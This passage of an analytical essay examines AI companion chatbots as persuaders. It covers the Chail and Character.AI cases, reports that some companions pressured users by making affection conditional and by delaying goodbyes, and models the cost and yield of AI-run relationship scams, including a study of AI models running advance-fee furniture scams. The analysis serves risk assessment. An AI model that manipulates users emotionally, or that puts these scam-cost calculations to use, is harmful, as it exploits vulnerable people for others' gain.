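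We cannot know what Chail would have done that December without Replika. He might have given up, found encouragement elsewhere or acted the same way. His illness, isolation and conversations with the companion coincided, and the loneliness that made him dangerous may also have led him to the companion. We also know about his case only because he went to Windsor. If a companion talks someone out of an attack early on, there is usually no court record.

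### The Character.AI lawsuits

The best-known American case concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. According to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*, he had downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, and his parents had hired a therapist for his mental health. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024, about seven months after his death. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the suit alleged his relationship with a chatbot led him to withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm.

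No court has tested these allegations. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, which meant only that they were legally arguable. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia's side dropped the case in October and cannot bring it again. The settlement terms are not in the court file.

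By 25 October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records on an app maker's website. Three other families' suits against Character.AI ended in settlements and dismissals that month. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and at least six more states sued it on 14 October, but no court had ruled on those claims.

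Character.AI's developer filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. The filing is not an admission, and Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had also struggled to make money. In autumn 2025, it had announced an end to open-ended chats for users under 18.

Even a verdict would have been weak evidence about M. The suits combined claims about a relationship with claims about missing safeguards, such as age checks, and a company could be liable for the missing safeguards whatever effect the relationship had. Heavy use could also result from a teenager's distress, and the four-week trial of voluntary chatbot use could not rule this out either.

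### Who directs the relationship

Attachment may give a companion influence that it can use later. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed the user and made their love depend on how much the user put into the relationship. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. De Freitas argues that such apps make people feel responsible for a companion as well as cared for by it. Someone who feels responsible for a partner has a reason to grant requests that they would refuse from a stranger. Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmer models slightly increased people's reliance on an AI also fits this view.

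On the other view, the user directs the relationship and the companion mostly agrees. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) described largely one-sided relationships in which they could concentrate on their own needs. One found it hard to tell whether the companion's answers were right or just what they wanted to hear. A high rate of compliance may show only that the companion has learned to recommend what users already intend to do.

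The same conversation can support both views. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, and her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. The companion agreed with her, but it also took her side against her family, which could make its opinion count for more the next time.

To tell the two apart, researchers need requests that go against what the user wants. Companions routinely make such requests in few situations. One is when users say goodbye, where the companions kept people for another minute or so, but most still left. In the advice studies the user wanted help, and Chail already had his own plan. This evidence fits the user-directed view better, but it comes mainly from brief contact or from companions that had no purpose of their own. It is little help in predicting what an attached user would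 do if a companion asked for something unwelcome.

Users also do not control what a companion will ask of them, because the company can change the companion. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. A company could also have a companion agree with someone for a year and then recommend a product. High sales alone would not show that attachment was responsible, since the chatbot in the shopping experiment persuaded people to choose sponsored books without any relationship.

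## Estimating a campaign's yield with and without a relationship

No published experiment appears to have measured the multiplier M for a month of contact. Anyone who wants to predict a long campaign's results has to combine figures from shorter studies, and the answer depends heavily on how they combine them. In the invented campaign below, the same numbers can make a relationship look 15 times or 1.5 times as effective as a cold request.

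### An invented campaign

A persuader asks 1,000 strangers to join a group during the first conversation, and 20 agree, a cold rate of 2%. The persuader starts talking with another 1,000 people from the same population but waits four weeks before asking. By then 100 are still in contact, and 30 of them agree.

Among those who stayed, the rate is 30%, which is 15 times the cold rate. But M is only 1.5, because the 900 dropouts count as refusals, and the 30 agreements are divided by the 20 that a cold approach would get. A recruiter who multiplied the cold yield by 15 would expect 300 recruits from every 1,000 strangers but would get 30.

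Neither figure measures how much the relationship changed the people who stayed. Suppose 12 of those 100 would have agreed on the first day, along with eight of the 900 who left. The relationship then raised the rate among those who stayed from 12% to 30%, a factor of 2.5. It gained 18 agreements from them but lost the eight from people who left.

M is the share of willing people who stay, multiplied by the factor by which the relationship raises the stayers' rate. Here that is 12/20 × 30/12, or 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5. If 60% of the willing people stay, the relationship has to raise their rate by a factor of 1.67 to match the yield without one.

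The 12 is a guess, and a campaign's own records can't provide the actual number, because nobody can receive the same first request both on day one and a month later. If willing people were no more likely to stay than anyone else, only two of the 20 would stay, and the increase would be the full 15 times. If all 20 stayed, it would be 1.5 times.

A randomised experiment can estimate M without knowing this number, but it needs many people. With 1,000 people in each group and results of 20 and 30, the 95% confidence interval for M is about 0.9 to 2.6. An experiment would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%.

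### Asking twenty times

Four weeks of weekday conversations give a persuader 20 opportunities to ask. If each request has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that someone refuses all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance that they agree at least once. Even without a relationship, repetition makes success nearly 17 times as likely as it is with a single request.

This calculation assumes that everyone is equally persuadable and that someone who refuses once is just as likely to agree the next time. Suppose instead that only 4% of people could ever be persuaded, and that each of them has a 50% chance of agreeing to any given request. The first request still succeeds with 2% of people, but repeated requests can never bring the total above 4%.

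| Requests | Everyone has a 2% chance each time | Only 4% can be persuaded, with a 50% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 4.0% |

Responses to a second request start to distinguish these cases. If everyone has the same chance, 2% of those who refused the first request agree to the second. If only 4% can be persuaded, about 1% agree to the second request and 0.5% to the third. A fundraiser who logs every request could measure how quickly the rate falls, as long as people who stop answering are still counted. Real populations probably lie between the two cases, since some people are more willing than others but circumstances also change.

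Comparing 20 requests during a friendship with one cold request could therefore give a ratio of 2 or 17 even if the friendship had no effect. To avoid this, researchers can make the same number of requests to both groups, or count only the answer to the first request after the relationship phase. If only 4% of people would ever agree to a stranger's request, a conversion rate clearly above 4% would be good evidence that the relationship had persuaded people whom repeated requests alone would not have persuaded.

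### Adding up changes of opinion

Opinions need a different formula, because they can shift a little in each session and drift back afterwards. Suppose that every session moves someone's opinion by e points, and that a share r of any earlier change is left when the next session begins. The total change is e after the first session, e + re after the second and e + re + r²e after the third. After n sessions it is

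e(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = e(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

To derive the right-hand side, we can call the total S. Multiplying S by r shifts every term along by one, so subtracting rS from S cancels everything except e − er^n. Dividing by 1 − r then gives the formula. As the number of sessions grows, r^n approaches zero and the total approaches e / (1 − r).

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of an AI conversation's effect remained after a month, so r is about 0.4 for monthly sessions. At that rate, repeated sessions can raise the total effect to at most 1.67 times that of one session. Two sessions give 1.4 times, so the second adds most of the possible gain.

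The value of r also depends on how researchers measure opinion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Averaged over three five-point questions, the effect was 0.363 points immediately and 0.206 five weeks later, so 57% remained. The share of people who supported the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points at first but was about 5 points higher at the follow-up, so less than 40% of the increase remained. The implied limit is 2.3 times the effect of one session on the first measure and 1.6 times on the second.

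More frequent sessions leave less time for the effect to fade. If it fell by a constant percentage each week, to 40% after four weeks, about 80% would remain after one week, and four weekly sessions would add up to 2.9 times the effect of one. By the same formula, 28 daily sessions would add up to nearly 19 times. If one session moved opinion by 10 points, the 28 together would move it by almost 190 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible.

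The formula assumes that the twentieth session moves opinion as much as the first, but this is untested. Later sessions may add less, because the persuader has already used the best arguments and the people who are easiest to persuade have already changed their views. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but they tested only single conversations.

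The formula could also underestimate the total, because it assumes that the effect keeps fading at the same rate, whereas the long follow-up of AI conversations suggested that a small part lasts. If 14% of each session's effect lasted and the effects added up, eleven monthly sessions would produce about 2.7 times the effect of one. Even a reliable total would not give M, because changes in opinion do not reliably predict who will act.

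### When almost nobody agrees cold

Very large requests, such as transferring one's savings, cause a different problem. Suppose none of 1,000 strangers agree to such a request on the first day, and five of another 1,000 agree after a month. The estimate of M is then five divided by zero, which is undefined. It would be 5 if one stranger had agreed on the first day, and 2.5 if two had. The difference between the groups is much more stable, at 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points in all three cases.

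We learn little from a huge ratio, even when we know the cold rate exactly. If one person in 10,000 would transfer their savings to a stranger, and 50 in 10,000 would after a month, M is 50. But a professional-looking website or a small fake profit might also multiply such a tiny rate many times. M is high here mainly because the request was so unreasonable on the first day.

Reporting the difference as well as the ratio shows how many more people the relationship persuades. If a relationship raises petition signing from 40% to 50%, M is only 1.25, but 100 more people sign for every 1,000 contacted. In the savings example, M is 40 times as large, but the relationship adds only about five people per 1,000. Those five may suffer far more harm than 100 signatures could cause, so the campaign that gains more people is not necessarily the one that matters more. Publishing both conversion rates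 would let readers calculate the ratio and the difference.

### Yield per person and yield per hour

The calculations so far do not include the persuader's time. Suppose every conversation in the invented campaign lasts 15 minutes. The 1,000 cold requests take 250 hours and produce 20 agreements, or one for every 12.5 hours.

In the month-long version, the 100 people who stay have 20 conversations each. If the 900 dropouts average four each, the total is 5,600 conversations, or 1,400 hours. The 30 agreements then take about 47 hours each. Compared with cold requests, the relationship produces 1.5 times as many agreements per person contacted but about a quarter as many per hour. In the same 1,400 hours, with an unlimited supply of strangers, the persuader could make 5,600 cold requests and get 112 agreements.

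The supply of strangers who will talk is limited, however. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisements, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations. A persuader who has already asked everyone within reach can get more agreements only by raising the yield per person.

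Which approach is cheaper depends on the cost of finding a person (c), the cost of one conversation (w) and the average number of conversations per person in the relationship campaign (k). The relationship produces agreements more cheaply than cold requests if

M > (c + kw) / (c + w)

When conversations cost very little compared with finding people, the right-hand side is close to 1, so even a small multiplier makes the relationship worthwhile. When finding people costs almost nothing, the right-hand side approaches k, which is 5.6 in the example, however cheap the conversations are, because the persuader could have used each one to ask somebody new.

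### What a conversation costs

Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of one AI conversation at about 5 cents. When they recruited people through an unpaid version of the same advertising campaign, the total cost was $3.68, so nearly all the money went on finding someone willing to talk.

*Tailored Truths* (2025) cites a report that trafficked scam workers in Myanmar were paid the equivalent of $722 a month, or $2.13 an hour. It warns that this figure is probably unrepresentative because conditions are inhumane and the pay often comes with extra fees. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, members of the public who acted as persuaders were paid £12 (about $16) an hour.

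The table applies these costs to the invented campaign, assuming that finding each person costs $3.63 and that human persuaders hold one conversation at a time.

| Persuader | Cost of a 15-minute conversation | Cost per agreement, cold | Cost per agreement after a month | M needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $0.05 | $184 | $130 | 1.06 |
| Trafficked worker | $0.53 | $208 | $220 | 1.6 |
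| Paid member of the public | $4.00 | $382 | $868 | 3.4 |

If M is 1.5, the month of conversation saves money when an AI does the talking but more than doubles the cost per agreement when a paid member of the public does. With the professional canvassers in the same research, who received £140 an hour, it would save money only if M exceeded 5.

If the persuader cannot find more people, the decision depends on the cost of the ten additional agreements, which take 4,600 extra conversations, or 460 each. Each additional agreement therefore costs $23 if AI holds the conversations and $1,840 if paid members of the public do. A campaign that could not have afforded long relationships before AI might now find them worthwhile, even if they worked no better.

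This advantage depends on people coming back without being paid. Chen and colleagues estimate that a conversation on the survey site Prolific costs $2.39, most of it for recruiting and paying the participant. If every conversation cost that much, the relationship would again need an M above 5.6, and free computing would hardly change the result. Chen and colleagues expect the costs of long-term use to be significant.

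A cold AI conversation may not be the cheapest alternative either. Chen and colleagues estimate that AI costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep its full experimental effect in the real world, while the advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest guess from 12 experts they consulted. At the median guess of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

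### Why coerced labour could still be cheaper

Insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed in late 2024 and 2025 said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying AI companies for access to their models. This seems to conflict with *Tailored Truths*, which puts the cost of a 15-minute debate with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at less than half a cent. By that estimate, AI was 119 times cheaper than a trafficked worker.

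The figure of 119 is based on a worker talking to one person at a time. Koorimannil, the trafficked worker in the Associated Press investigation, used AI-based software to chat with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift. Dividing $2.13 by 100 gives about 2 cents per hour for each chat, almost the same as the 1.8 cents for GPT-4o-mini. The comparison is rough, because someone who shares a worker with 100 others presumably gets few messages an hour.

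Keeping up a false identity for weeks also takes more computing than a short debate. Gressel and colleagues' AI partner used larger models than GPT-4o-mini, and its daily instructions included summaries of all earlier days plus the last 20 messages. But the reported pay leaves out the cost of housing, food and the protection that compound managers secure from local authorities. The insiders may well have been right about their own operations at the time, but this does not show that coerced labour will remain cheaper.

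More recent figures suggest that AI now costs very little for short scams. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten AI models offer free furniture and ask for a delivery fee of $70, or $35 in advance. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, about 1.5 cents each, including the AI models that played the buyers. With the four cheapest sellers, the cost was under half a cent per payment.

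Those payments don't show how many real people would pay, because the buyers were AI models instructed to want the furniture. The cost per conversation is more useful. If only one real person in 1,000 sent $35, the scammer would spend about $15 on conversations for each payment. Cheap AI can therefore also make cold requests profitable, even at a success rate that wouldn't cover a human worker's wages.

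Computing prices may also keep falling. In a case study by the chip maker AMD, a Character.AI executive says AMD's hardware halved Character.AI's cost per token, the unit of text a language model processes. AMD has an obvious interest in publishing such a figure. Lower computing costs would favour long relationships mainly where finding people remains expensive.

Scammers who send mass messages can find new people cheaply, so the low cost of conversation alone does not explain why they spend weeks on one target. By the formula above, a relationship is worthwhile only if it multiplies income per person contacted by nearly as much as it multiplies the number of conversations. Larger payments can achieve that even when M is 1. A shorter relationship requires a smaller increase in income, so a four-day deadline could be more profitable than a month of chat even if it persuaded fewer people.
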